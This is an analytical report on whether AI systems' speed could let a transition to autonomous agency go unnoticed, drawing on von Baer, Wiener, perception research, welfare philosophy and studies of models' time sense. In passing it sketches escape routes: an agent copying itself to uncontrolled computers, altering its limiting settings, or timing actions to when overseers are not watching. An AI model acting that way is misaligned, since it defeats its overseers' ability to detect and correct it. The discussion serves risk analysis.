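# Differences in speed between humans and AI systems, and the risk of sudden changes that nobody notices

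## Background: the argument, and how long a human moment lasts

A language model, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) system behind chatbots, can write a page of text in seconds, while a person needs many minutes. Several writers warn that if an AI system can carry out a long series of actions within what a person experiences as one moment, it could also start acting on its own before anyone noticed.

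Such a change is a transition to autonomous agency, after which the AI system pursues goals over many steps without human direction. The transition is sudden if it finishes before the people responsible have detected it and responded. The warning is based on the idea, much older than computers, that an observer's speed determines which events they can see.

### The fast observer and the slow observer

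In October 1860 the naturalist Karl Ernst von Baer gave the opening address to the Russian Entomological Society, which included a thought experiment about time. He reckoned that a person needs about a sixth of a second, and at least a tenth, to become conscious of a sense impression, so each second of human life holds six to ten moments. He then imagined a life shortened a thousandfold, from eighty years to twenty-nine days, with the pulse and senses sped up by the same factor so that the person experienced just as much. That person could follow a musket ball in flight. If born at new moon, they would watch the moon grow and shrink once and conclude that it had gone for good. If the life were a thousand times shorter still, about forty minutes, animals would seem motionless. The observer could at best infer that an animal had changed its place, as people now infer the movement of the stars.

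Von Baer then imagined the opposite case, a person slowed down a thousandfold. To that person, a year would seem to last eight and three quarter hours. The sun would cross the sky in about a minute, leaving a fiery trail. A mushroom would seem to appear full grown, because it would finish growing before the person could see it happen.

The American psychologist William James brought the idea to English readers in 1890 in *The Principles of Psychology*. He imagined that people could distinguish 10,000 events in a second instead of barely ten. The movements of living things would then be too slow to see, and the sun would appear to stand still. James's short version combines two of von Baer's cases, because he uses a factor of a thousand but describes animals as von Baer did for a factor of a million.

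That slip matters for the popular picture in which people look like statues to an AI system. If a hand reaches for a switch at one metre per second, it would seem to move at one millimetre per second to an observer a thousand times faster. That is slow but plainly in motion, at several times the speed of the tip of a wall clock's minute hand. To an observer a million times faster, the hand would move more slowly than the tip of the hour hand and would look frozen. The speed-up factor is how many times faster one system completes a given piece of work than another, in clock time. It applies to that particular piece of work, not to a system as a whole.

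Von Baer imagined people who were faster at everything. He sped up their perception, pulse and movements together, but left the outside world unchanged and deliberately gave them no new senses. No machine is faster in this uniform way. An AI system may write far faster than a person and still wait just as long for a supplier to answer an email. Other animals are probably the closest real counterpart to von Baer's people. James thought it rash to deny that species differ in how finely they divide time, and the biologist Jakob von Uexküll later studied these differences. *Time-plans of the organisms* explains that Uexküll used "moment" to mean the length of time within which an organism can notice no movement, and that this length varies between species.

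The slowed-down half of the thought experiment is more useful as a warning about AI. People are in the position of von Baer's observer, who sees the mushroom only once it has grown. That observer misses the growth, but the mushroom stays in plain view, and how soon someone finds it depends on where and how often they look. A change too fast to follow can likewise leave results that a slow observer discovers later.

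### Wiener's two time scales and Samuel's reply

A century after von Baer, the mathematician Norbert Wiener took up the question of speed in machines. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science*, was a lecture he had given in Chicago the previous December. The press took the lecture as an alarm. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper clipping about him headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil".

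Wiener argued that a machine that is faster than its operators, even if it is not clever, can finish a task long before they understand how it did it. Their criticism then comes too late to be useful. He gave the example of a car that may hit a wall before the driver can see the wall and reach the brake.

Wiener attributed the failure to a lack of feedback. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and still be unable to stand, because the patient cannot sense the body's position. An operator who has a working off switch but no information about when to use it has the same problem. Wiener also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt making unsaleable bottles, because he learns six months late that production should have stopped.

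The factory is the more instructive case. A person can see every step of the bottle making as it happens, but the owner still gets into trouble because bottles pile up faster than news of the market reaches the person who could stop the line. A control gap is the difference between the speed of a process and the speed at which its controllers can follow and correct it. In Wiener's examples, one gap is about a second and the other is half a year.

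Wiener went further and held that the trouble comes from the mismatch in speed, whichever party is faster. He wrote that two controllers on very different time scales do not "gear together". Sometimes the human is the faster one, as in science, which moves so slowly that fifty years are like a day in a person's life. An individual scientist can survey only a small stretch of the process and judges poorly where it is going. For cases in which nobody can intervene in time, Wiener advised builders to be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they want.

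Wiener cited as evidence IBM's checkers programs, which learned to beat their own programmer after ten to twenty hours of play. He thought such programs had escaped the full control of their makers. Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* that September. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel insists that a machine is not a genie and has no will. He argues that, apart from rare malfunctions, everything that comes out of a machine was put into it by someone, and that any intentions it appears to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down.

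Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) wrote that artificial intelligence is neither a myth nor a threat to man. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) praised another of Wiener's papers as level-headed and contrasted it with the 1960 article.

This reply addresses originality and will, but it does not refute the point about time scales. A machine with no intentions except its programmer's can still finish carrying out a mistaken instruction before the programmer sees the mistake, just as the car in Wiener's example hits the wall without intending anything. Samuel's objection works better against the word "autonomous". If every aim in a machine comes from its programmer, no number of fast steps will give it aims of its own. That was a strong argument when people wrote each rule by hand. Developers now train language models on large bodies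 of text and on graded attempts at tasks, and nobody writes down the rules that result, so "nothing comes out which has not been put in" is much harder to defend.

### How long a human moment lasts

Whether a machine can act within one human moment depends on how long that moment lasts. The perceptual moment, the span within which a person does not separate events in time, lasts roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds (thousandths of a second), depending on the sense and the test, though some tests give values well outside that range.

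The oldest method is to present two brief signals and shorten the interval until the subject reports only one. In the physiologist Sigmund Exner's results, which James collected, two clicks still sounded like two when they were about 2 milliseconds apart. Two sparks at the centre of the visual field had to be 44 milliseconds apart to be seen as two, or 76 if one of them fell at the edge. With signals to two different senses, the smallest noticeable interval ranged from 53 milliseconds (a touch and then a light) to 160 (a light and then a sound). Researchers now speak of a window of simultaneity, the range of intervals over which two signals seem to arrive together. It is even harder to judge which signal came first. James noted that with a rapid series of flashes and clicks, people are sure that some time has passed but may still get the order backwards.

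Another figure comes from flicker fusion experiments, which speed up a flashing light until the viewer reports a steady glow. James put the limit at 20 to 30 impressions per second on one spot of the retina. Later laboratories used brighter lamps and found thresholds of 50 to 60 flashes per second, or about 17 to 20 milliseconds per flash.

These numbers measure different things. When Exner's sparks were 15 milliseconds apart, they were too close to look like two, but viewers could tell which direction the light had jumped. The visual system had registered an order in time that the viewers could not report as an order. So the nervous system still takes in information within a span of 100 milliseconds.

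The psychologist John Stroud coined the term "perceptual moment" in the 1950s. He proposed that the brain takes in the world in separate frames of about a tenth of a second, like a film, and that people cannot perceive the order of events within a frame. Psychologists have disputed this ever since. The main alternative theory is that the brain uses a window of similar length that slides continuously.

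In 1968 D. A. Allport tested whether perception comes in fixed frames or through a sliding window. He showed observers lines, one after another in a repeating cycle, so fast that all but one seemed present at once. The missing line looked like a shadow moving across the display. If perception comes in fixed frames, each new frame begins where the last one ended, and the shadow should drift against the order of the lines. If the window slides, the shadow should drift with the order, which is what observers saw. This result counts against Stroud's frames.

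The idea of discrete perception survived in other forms. Signorelli (2017), in *Types of Cognition and its Implications for future High-Level Cognitive Machines*, sides with researchers who distinguish a fast, continuous, unconscious stage of about 40 milliseconds from a slow, discrete stage of about 200 milliseconds. On this account, people become conscious of what they see only after 200 to 400 milliseconds. The essay *The Specious Present (and the AIs Living in Our Future)* puts the delay at 80 to 100 milliseconds. The disagreement is partly about what should count as being conscious of something.

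This report doesn't need to settle the dispute between frames and sliding windows, because both blur events less than a tenth of a second apart and neither would hide a process that takes two seconds.

A more serious ambiguity is that "moment" can also mean the stretch of time that a person feels as "now", which psychologists call the specious present. James thought that its core was the last dozen seconds or less; *The Specious Present (and the AIs Living in Our Future)* gives two to three seconds. An AI system that acts "within one human moment" in this sense has at least twenty times as long as one that acts within a perceptual moment. People can also follow what happens within the specious present, as when a listener hears every note in a bar of music. Only the perceptual moment is so short that people can't follow what happens within it.

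People miss slower events too. Von Baer described how a passing sledge brushed against him one night in Astrakhan. He found himself lying against an earth bank with blood on his face, and had not felt himself fall. He took this as evidence that each change of consciousness takes a certain amount of time. But a fall from standing height lasts half a second or more, which is several perceptual moments, so a lapse of attention or memory is a likelier explanation.

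Responding to an event takes longer than noticing it. In a test of simple reaction time, the subject knows which signal is coming and has one movement to make. James reports an average of 184 milliseconds for Exner's foot, and 200 to 250 milliseconds is typical today for pressing a key in response to a light. Dangers are seldom as clear as the signal in a test. American road-design standards allow 2.5 seconds for a driver to see an obstacle and start braking, and roughly 3 to 9 seconds where the scene is complicated.

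An operator who has to understand what an AI system did will probably read a log, the file in which a computer records its actions. Adults read English prose silently at about 240 words a minute, so a 500-word page takes about two minutes, and a page of a log takes longer because it is denser. People could not get much faster at this. *The Specious Present (and the AIs Living in Our Future)* cites an estimate by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, of the California Institute of Technology, that people consciously process only about ten bits of information per second, whether they are reading, typing or doing sums.

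Organisations usually take longer to act than individuals. In an emergency, they may get the right people on a call within half an hour, but otherwise they need days to arrange a meeting. Making rules takes even longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024.

The table lists these times in order. The last column shows how long a human would need to do the work that a system with a speed-up factor of 1,000 would do in the same clock time. The factor is illustrative and was chosen to match von Baer's.

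| Human process | Clock time | How obtained | Human-paced work at a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing two clicks as two | 2 milliseconds | Exner, in James | 2 seconds |
| Seeing a light flicker (one flash at the limit) | 17–20 milliseconds | Raising the flash rate until the light looks steady | 17–20 seconds |
| Seeing two sparks as two | 44 milliseconds | Exner, in James | 44 seconds |
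| Perceptual moment | 50–100 milliseconds | Working range across senses and tests | 50–100 seconds |
| Separating signals to two senses | 53–160 milliseconds | Exner, in James | 1–3 minutes |
| Simple reaction | 180–250 milliseconds | Pressing a key or pedal at a signal | 3–4 minutes |
| Becoming conscious of a sight | 200–400 milliseconds | Signorelli; other estimates are lower | 3–7 minutes |
| Recognising a danger and starting to respond | 2.5–9 seconds | Allowances in road design | 40 minutes to 2.5 hours |
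| Reading a page of log | 2 minutes or more | 500 words at 240 words a minute | 33 hours or more |
| Convening a meeting | Half an hour to several days | Rough estimate | 3 weeks to several years |
| Passing a rule | Months to years | EU AI Act: 3 years and 3 months | About 3,300 years for the AI Act |

As the last column shows, even this very fast system would do less than two minutes' worth of human work in one perceptual moment, but most of a working week's worth while somebody reads a single page about it. The perceptual moment makes the warning dramatic, but nearly all of the time that people give a fast system comes from the longer intervals further down the table.

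The first part of that time is detection lag, the clock time between the start of an event and when a responsible person becomes aware of it. The second is response time, the clock time people then need to understand the event and act on it. Most rows of the table are parts of response time. Detection lag has no natural length because it depends on whether anybody is watching, and in some recorded incidents it has been far longer than the event itself.

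### The argument step by step

A language model produces text one token at a time, and a token is about three quarters of an English word. An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, without a person directing each step.

Serial speed is how fast steps can follow one another when each depends on the last. Parallel work consists of steps that can run side by side. Ten thousand copies of a model can read ten thousand pages in the time one copy takes to read one, but they cannot finish a proof of ten thousand steps any sooner than one copy if every step builds on the one before. Popular accounts often mix up the two. *The Specious Present (and the AIs Living in Our Future)* adds up all the conversations a large AI service holds at once and concludes that a busy day for the service contains more "moments" than any human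 life. Such a service does many things in parallel, but serving a million other users does not make it think any faster about one user's question.

With these terms the argument can take the form of four premises and a conclusion.

1. AI systems take many more steps per second than people do.
2. Within one perceptual moment, such a system could complete a long chain of actions with real effects.
3. People cannot notice or stop a process that ends before their detection lag and response time have run.
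4. A transition to autonomous agency could consist of such a chain.

Therefore a transition to autonomous agency could happen without anyone noticing it.

Writers usually support the first two premises by comparing hardware. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Andrew Critch, for example, compare the speed of computer chips with that of neurons. *The Specious Present (and the AIs Living in Our Future)* describes a system that reads a scene, reasons about it and responds "between two frames of your conscious experience". This description is of AI that runs on a chip in a car or a pair of glasses. The essay says it does not apply to a chatbot on a distant server, which takes between half a second and four seconds to answer.

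The conclusion does not stand or fall with the perceptual moment, however. Let *T* be the clock time that the chain of actions takes, *D* the detection lag and *R* the response time. A transition is sudden when

*T* < *D* + *R*.

The premise about perceptual moments is much stricter than this, because it requires *T* to be under about a tenth of a second. A chain that takes two days can satisfy the inequality if the responsible people look at the logs once a week. A critic who shows that no AI agent does anything of consequence in 100 milliseconds has therefore refuted the most striking version of the argument, but not the less dramatic one. In that version, which would cover Wiener's bottle factory, changes go unnoticed partly because they are fast and partly because people aren't paying attention.

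A defender of human control can object to the argument because both *D* and *R* in this inequality are partly a matter of choice. The third premise is about people, but people can install automatic alarms and cut-offs that react in milliseconds, provided that someone has foreseen what they should detect.

The premises support "unnoticed" only in the sense that a transition could be over before anyone noticed it. Whether it then stays hidden is a separate question, as with von Baer's mushroom. If people find the result an hour later and can undo it, the harm may be small. Wiener worried about actions that are both fast and irrevocable, but the four premises don't imply that the chain is irreversible.

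The weakest step in the argument is probably the claim that a transition to agency could consist of a fast chain of actions. An airbag detects a crash and inflates in around 50 milliseconds, which has large physical effects within a single perceptual moment, yet nobody thinks of an airbag as an agent. Pursuing goals without outside direction is a pattern of conduct, and a pattern takes time to form. A defender of the argument can reply that the decisive step might still be short. An AI agent could copy itself to a computer that its operators do not control, or change the settings that limit what it may do, and the long stretch of undirected conduct would come afterwards. That reply is reasonable, but the sudden event is then a loss of control over the system rather than a transition to agency, and people have as long as the later conduct lasts to notice it.

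A transition could also go unnoticed for reasons other than speed. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, list "unrecognized prepotence" among their risk scenarios. Prepotence is, roughly, the capacity to transform the world in ways that humanity could not stop. In that scenario, people release a system without realising that it has this capacity. Even if they had time to watch every step, they could still miss the significance of what they saw.

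Finally, the conclusion is about what *could* happen, and the premises don't establish how likely it is. One could start from the same facts and conclude instead that differences in speed make transitions vary more in how long they take and how they unfold, without making sudden ones typical. For example, suppose two transitions each take ten hours, one consisting entirely of computation and the other of one hour of computation and nine hours of waiting for people to answer messages. If the computation becomes a thousand times faster, the first takes 36 seconds, while the second still takes a little over nine hours. An overseer who checked every eight hours would have caught both in progress before the speed-up. Afterwards, the overseer would still catch the second but would almost always find the first already finished.

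Supporters of the warning will point to the 36 seconds, but those who hold the rival view will reply that the gap between the two cases has grown from zero to nine hours, and that nobody has shown which case a real transition to autonomous agency would resemble.

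## What "subjective time" could mean for an AI system

Von Baer's sped-up people did more in each second than everyone else, each second felt longer to them, and they judged the passing of time by their own faster lives. A writer who says that an AI system could live through a year of "subjective time" in a day may mean any of these three things, and a machine can have some of them without the others.

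The speed-up factor compares how fast two systems do the same work, using only clock time. Felt duration is how long a stretch of time seems to the one experiencing it, if there is such an experience. A sense of time is the ability to estimate how much clock time has passed or will pass. A system can track time more accurately than any person without feeling anything, as a kitchen timer presumably does.

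### One model on two kinds of chip

In August 2026 OpenAI began offering one of its language models, GPT-5.6 Sol, at a second, much faster speed. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), the faster service generates up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed. At top speed, a 3,000-token answer takes 4 seconds instead of 56.

The difference comes from the chips. Most AI chips keep a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it writes, in separate memory and have to fetch them for every token. The chip maker Cerebras builds one huge processor from a whole silicon wafer, so the weights sit beside the circuits that use them. Cerebras (2026) says that the fast service uses the same weights, numerical precision and reasoning settings as the standard one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also sells a *Fast mode* that offers up to 2.5 times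 as many tokens per second from the same model, with no change in its capabilities.

A language model chooses each token using its weights, the text so far and a random draw. The time since the last token does not affect the choice. With the same random draws, the slow and fast chips would produce the same text, apart from tiny rounding differences, so the model could not use that text to identify which chips it was running on. Anthropic's service records the speed, but in a data field that goes to the customer with the reply.

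The speed-up factor changes greatly between the two services, though for whole tasks it changes less than the headline figure suggests. Cerebras found that the fast service finished a sample of professional tasks 5.6 times faster and a set of difficult exam questions 6.9 times faster. The model's sense of time doesn't change, because the model has no new information about time. Nobody knows whether the model has any felt duration. Even if it does, philosophers disagree about whether running it faster would make a difference that matters.

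### Whether a faster mind feels more time

Most philosophers who have raised the question assume that subjective time is what counts for wellbeing. Andreas Mogensen's *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2023) cites Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, Jason Schukraft, and Carl Shulman and Bostrom as examples. Shulman and Bostrom rely on this assumption when they argue that digital minds could one day account for most of the wellbeing in the world, partly because such minds might fit many lifetimes of experience into a few hours.

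Mogensen thinks the assumption is unsupported. In the final version of the paper, published in the journal *Noûs* in 2025, Mogensen starts from the fact that a pain is worse the longer it lasts, and asks which kind of duration makes it worse. If subjective duration matters, it has to be something in the experience itself, not the person's belief about how long it lasted. Someone who was in pain for six minutes but is convinced it was five is no better off for the mistake.

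Psychologists have some evidence that how fast time seems to pass is distinct from how much time people judge has passed. For sounds of up to half a minute, people's reports that time is dragging or flying are unrelated to their estimates of how long the sound lasted. People with depression often feel that time passes slowly, yet they estimate durations about as well as anyone else.

Comparing different kinds of minds is harder. A hummingbird or a sped-up digital mind would be used to its own pace, so time would presumably seem to it to pass neither quickly nor slowly. Mogensen therefore considers two candidates for what changes in a person when time seems to slow down, and asks whether either normally has a different value in other minds.

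Subjective time could mean the speed of thought. The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips have used this idea to explain why time seems to slow down in emergencies. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour recalled that the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, though it took a few seconds. On this theory, people in danger think faster, notice that outside events are slow compared with their thoughts, and experience this as time slowing down.

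Mogensen finds this plausible as an account of the feeling but sees no reason why it should make a pain worse. Faster thoughts may lead someone to dwell on a pain or panic about it, but then the pain is worse because it is more intense. If its intensity stays the same, the speed of the sufferer's thoughts and memories seems irrelevant. There is also no obvious unit for an "amount" of thinking. Mogensen compares measuring it across very different minds to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

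The other candidate is the number of frames of experience per second, an idea that goes back to von Baer. The philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme holds that consciousness comes in discrete frames and that each frame feels like one unit of time. An animal or machine with more frames per second would then experience more felt time per second. Mogensen accepts for the sake of argument that experience comes in frames, and tests three possible reasons why more of them would make a pain worse.

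- Frames might simply be the units in which experience comes, so that more frames of pain are more pain. But a mind with continuous experience seems possible too, and counting frames gives absurd results for it. If unbroken experience counts as one long frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse for such a mind than one second of it.
- Shorter frames might reveal peaks of pain that longer frames average out. This makes the pain worse if badness rises faster than intensity. Suppose that badness is the square of intensity. A second at intensity 8 followed by a second at 2 then scores 68, while two seconds at the average of 5 score 50. But a perfectly steady pain has no peaks to reveal, so more frames would not make it any worse.
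- There might be short gaps of unconsciousness between frames. If faster frames shrink the gaps, pain fills more of each minute.

The third answer comes with a limit. Suppose that each frame lasts *x* milliseconds and each gap *y* milliseconds. Closing the gaps completely multiplies the time spent in pain by

1 + *y*/*x*.

With frames of 30 milliseconds and gaps of 20, the factor is at most about 1.7. For a digital mind to suffer a million times more per minute in this way, minds like ours would have to be conscious for only a millionth of their waking lives. Mogensen also points out that this answer gives up the original claim, since the pain is worse because it fills more clock time.

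Many people find a thought experiment about copies more convincing than any of these theories. Suppose engineers record every detail of a woman's nervous system throughout her life, and later run the recording as a conscious simulation. One run takes decades and another less than an hour. Each copy goes through the same experiences and can't tell how fast it is running, so it seems their lives must be equally good, which would make clock time irrelevant to how good a life is.

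Mogensen replies that whether the copies "can't tell the difference" depends on which moments one compares. Ten minutes after each copy starts, their experiences are completely different. Matching the same points in their lives instead already assumes that subjective time is the right measure. A neutral rule would be that two experiences are indistinguishable if there is any way to pair their moments so that the subject can't tell the paired moments apart. But if a mind with almost no memory feels a constant pain, that rule makes one second of the pain indistinguishable from two, because each moment *t* of the short pain can be paired with the matching moment 2*t* of the long one. Yet the longer pain is surely worse.

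This last example is less damaging to subjective time than it looks, because a defender can answer that the mind in pain for two seconds goes through twice as much mental processing, whereas the slow and fast copies of the woman go through the same amount. That defence relies on the amount of processing instead of on what the subject can tell. Mogensen replies that computer science describes a computation as a series of steps and ignores how long each one takes, but that this is a limitation of the description, and real minds exist in time. He claims only that supporters of felt duration have yet to explain why it matters, not that he has proved it irrelevant.

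*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, begins by arguing that felt duration can differ from clock time. Its example is a person whose every mental process runs at a tenth of the normal speed. If the person's experience did not slow down too, they would experience a conversation before it took place. That would be absurd, so the thesis concludes that a mind's experience must keep pace with its processes.

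The thesis then accepts the speed of thought as the best account of felt duration and offers a different view of value. On what it calls the container view, lives are where the world's wellbeing is stored. On the subject view, wellbeing matters only because it matters to somebody, so what counts is how much of it happens to that person, and more happens to a sped-up mind per minute. The thesis also argues that since we measure happiness and suffering as the subject feels them, measuring their duration by a clock would be inconsistent. But it concedes that the extra value is hard to find at any single moment.

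Both theories concern beings that undoubtedly have experiences, and neither transfers easily to a chatbot. A chatbot takes in nothing from outside while it writes a reply, so there are no outside events for its thoughts to outpace. One could treat each token as a frame, but nobody has shown that tokens have anything to do with experience.

### Shanahan on a mind that can be paused

In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist and philosopher at Imperial College London, writes directly about language models. He considers the ordinary chatbot of early 2024, without tools or memory of earlier conversations.

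A language model computes each token separately. Its operators can stop it between messages, between tokens or partway through a token, use the computers for something else and resume a week later, and the text will come out the same. A brain can't pause like this, and if a cook's brain did stop for a minute, the food would keep cooking and the pan would boil over.

William James compared a mind confined to an instant to a glow-worm spark, which lights up only the point it covers. In human experience, he thought, the present is more like a saddle from which people look a little way into the past and the future. Shanahan thinks the design of language models doesn't force us to conclude that any experience they had would be confined to an instant. Each computation draws on the whole conversation so far and predicts what comes next, so it involves something of both past and future.

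In another image, Shanahan compares experience to a string of beads. Human experience would be like a string of pearls, each much like the last, because the world around a person changes gradually. A language model's beads would all be different colours, because one token does not resemble the next. Change stands out only against something stable, so such a mind would not experience change as people do. Shanahan also imagines a self that begins with a conversation, becomes briefly active with each message and lies dormant in between. If so, no time would pass for the model while a user slept between two messages.

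Shanahan himself insists that these are poetic images, not findings, and he doubts that there is any hidden fact about how time feels to a chatbot. His point about pausing is a fact about how the software works, but it holds only while the model's input stays the same. An AI agent that is trading shares or repairing a running website is in the cook's position, because the market or the website keeps changing during the pause.

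### What language models know about time

Experiments can settle more about the sense of time than about felt duration. Language models know a great deal about how time feels to people. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (Bao and Srikumar, 2026) turns five known illusions of time into 6,684 pairs of very short stories. In one pair, Emily spends an evening doing household chores or an equally long evening lying on the floor watching a ceiling fan. The question is which evening felt longer to her, and psychologists would predict the one spent watching the fan.

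The researchers tested 60 people and 14 models on 250 hand-checked pairs, asking both how long the events felt to the character and how long they felt to read about. People showed the predicted illusion in seven of the ten combinations of illusion and viewpoint. The models leaned the same way wherever people did, but chose the predicted answer 17 percentage points more often on average. For stories like Emily's, people chose it 70 per cent of the time and models 84 per cent. The models were predicting how time feels to someone else, which they could have learned from books, so the results are no evidence of a clock inside the model, despite the paper's title.

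For its own time, a model could count tokens. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, propose that models treat tokens as units of time. The clock time of a reply is the number of tokens multiplied by the seconds each one takes:

*T*(clock) = *T*(tokens) × *V*.

They ran three experiments on open models, whose weights anyone can download. In one, they showed six models 300 pairs of chatbot replies, told them the writing speed was constant, and asked which reply in each pair had taken longer to write. The models were right 67 to 92 per cent of the time, and 93 to 100 per cent when they were also given the token counts. The researchers then added false timestamps that gave the longer reply the shorter time. When given both timestamps and token counts, the two smallest models followed the timestamps in 13 and 16 per cent of cases, while the two models trained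 to reason at length did so in 94 and 99 per cent.

In the second experiment, the models answered 2,017 questions, with and without a plea to hurry. The plea shortened their answers by an average of 5 to 11 per cent, depending on the set of questions, and barely reduced their accuracy. In the third, a model played a game in which it had to find a bomb on a grid of 64 squares. Thinking used up the available time, at a rate such as five seconds per 500 tokens, and the model could see how much was left. Two of the four models tested wrote less as time ran out. Of the other two, one wrote little throughout, and one wrote less after its first move even when there was no time limit.

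Wang and colleagues conclude that models have some awareness of time passing. The results fit equally well with the models having learned only that longer texts take longer to write, that a person in a hurry wants a short answer, and that a low number on a countdown means they should hurry. None of the experiments required a model to work out *V* for itself, and *V* is what changes when a company moves a model to faster chips.

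Models do much worse when they aren't told how much time is left. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes, with each message using up the time it would take a person to say it. Agents told the deadline only at the start reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations, compared with 97 when every message came with the number of seconds left. With a limit on turns instead of minutes, the same model reached a deal at least 98 per cent of the time, so a lack of negotiating ability does not explain the failures. The countdown may have worked partly by making the deadline more prominent, since in later tests a verbal cue of urgency sometimes helped more than the exact figure.

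Agents also tend to overlook the time that passes between messages. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) looks at how they decide whether to use a tool when earlier information may be out of date. Without timestamps, their decisions matched human preferences about as often as random guesses would, and adding timestamps alone did not solve the problem.

Models are no better at estimating how long their own work takes. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models to predict how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, then timed them. OpenAI's GPT-5 typically overestimated by a factor of six, and its older GPT-4o by a factor of nearly four. Two small open models guessed too low on average, and their guesses were unrelated to the actual times. GPT-5 also had to predict which of two tasks would take longer. In the 11 pairs where the harder-looking task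 was quicker, it was right only twice, which is worse than guessing, though the sample is small.

Estimates made after the work was finished were no better. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for a typical answer that took 8, but it also reported "30 seconds" for agent tasks that had run for ten minutes. Garikaparthi's explanation is that models learn from their training texts how long tasks take people, but have no access to their own speed or to the time that has passed. Writing 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 on a home computer, and the model can't detect which it is running on.

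People who program with AI agents see the same error on a larger scale. Eivind Kjosbakken wrote in *Towards Data Science* in August 2026 that Claude estimated three to four weeks for a chatbot feature that took a day. Clinton Stark reported in *Stark Insider* that Claude estimated six to eight hours of coding for one phase of a project and finished it in about ten minutes, roughly forty times faster. Each estimate would have been reasonable for a human programmer. These are anecdotes, but they fit Garikaparthi's measurements.

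An agent can easily work around this mistake by reading the computer's clock, but the mistake could still mislead the people in charge. A manager who is told the work will take "six to eight hours" and plans to check after three will find that it ended long before. The agent's poor sense of time then lengthens the detection lag, even though nobody was hiding anything.

### The sense that the risk argument needs

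A transition is sudden if *T* < *D* + *R*, where *T* is the length of the transition, *D* is the detection lag and *R* is the response time, all in clock time. If an agent moves to chips on which it finishes whole tasks in a sixth of the time, *T* for a transition made up of such tasks also falls to a sixth, while *D* and *R* stay the same unless the overseers speed up too. The condition doesn't depend on whether the agent feels anything or how long an hour seems to it.

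The argument therefore depends only on the speed-up factor. Being certain that machines will never be conscious is no reason to dismiss the warning, and the warning would be no stronger if people really did look like statues to a fast AI system. Felt duration matters a great deal for the separate question of how people ought to treat AI systems, if any of them have experiences.

An agent doesn't need a sense of time either. An agent that expects a job to take a week still finishes it in ten minutes. The exception would be an agent that deliberately acted while nobody was looking, which would need to know the time and its overseers' habits. It could get the time from any computer and perhaps learn the habits from a shared calendar.

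## How much an AI system can do in one human moment

The argument's first two premises are that AI systems take many more steps per second than people do, and that such a system could complete a long chain of actions with real effects within one perceptual moment. The boldest versions of these claims rest on thought experiments and the speed of electronic parts. Anyone can now check the claims against the measured speeds of working language models.

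### A falling teacup and a station platform

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a system that can do what a human mind does, but much faster. The simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a brain detailed enough to think as that brain would.

In *On the potential of superfast minds*, Milan quotes Bostrom's description of an imagined emulation that runs ten thousand times faster than a biological brain. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, the fall would seem to the emulation to last several hours, long enough to order a new cup, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. At a million times the speed of a brain, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

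Most of these sums are right, but the time given for the teacup's fall is too long. A cup dropped from one metre lands in 0.45 seconds, which would be 75 minutes to a mind ten thousand times faster. For the fall to last three hours to that mind, the cup would have to drop from nearly six metres.

Bostrom assumes the speed-up. He describes what life would be like for such a mind, but the passage gives no evidence that any machine could run one. If one did exist, the second premise would be easy to defend, because the mind would have nearly 17 minutes to think during a human perceptual moment of 100 milliseconds.

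Andrew Critch used the same contrast to persuade people of the danger from AI. Critch had found that when people heard one story about dangerous AI, they thought of a way to prevent that scenario and stopped worrying. In 2022 Critch recommended first showing them a slow-motion film in which people on a station platform hardly move, then asking them to imagine AI systems worldwide deciding and acting ten million times faster than people, so that one calendar year holds ten million years of machine time. People would be like plants or rocks to such a civilisation, and it might take them apart for materials.

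The film's maker appears to have shot it at 1,300 frames per second, and it plays at 50, which slows the people down by a factor of 26. The ten-million figure is almost 400,000 times larger.

### Where the factor of ten million comes from

The factor of ten million compares the parts of a computer with the parts of a brain. A neuron fires at most about 200 times per second, while the clock that paces a computer chip ticks about two billion times per second. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, lists this ratio among the hardware advantages of digital minds, along with signals that travel about two million times faster than those between neurons.

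Even if the ratio compares only parts, it depends on which neuron is chosen. The fastest neurons can fire close to 1,000 times per second, while many fire only about once per second, so the same division could give two million or two billion.

A more basic problem is that neither a single transistor nor a single neuron thinks. An AI model needs many operations to produce one token. Kimi K2.6, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token, according to VentureBeat (2026). Each weight used requires roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 64 billion operations, and each operation involves many transistors. A processor that did two billion operations per second, one after another, would need 32 seconds for a single token. A person talking at a normal pace says a token's worth of speech in 0.3 seconds,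 so going by clock rate alone, the machine would be about a hundred times slower.

Real systems are much faster than this because they carry out huge numbers of operations in parallel, as the brain does. A neuron firing 200 times per second fires only 20 times in one perceptual moment, but people can recognise a face within a few such moments because billions of neurons are working at once.

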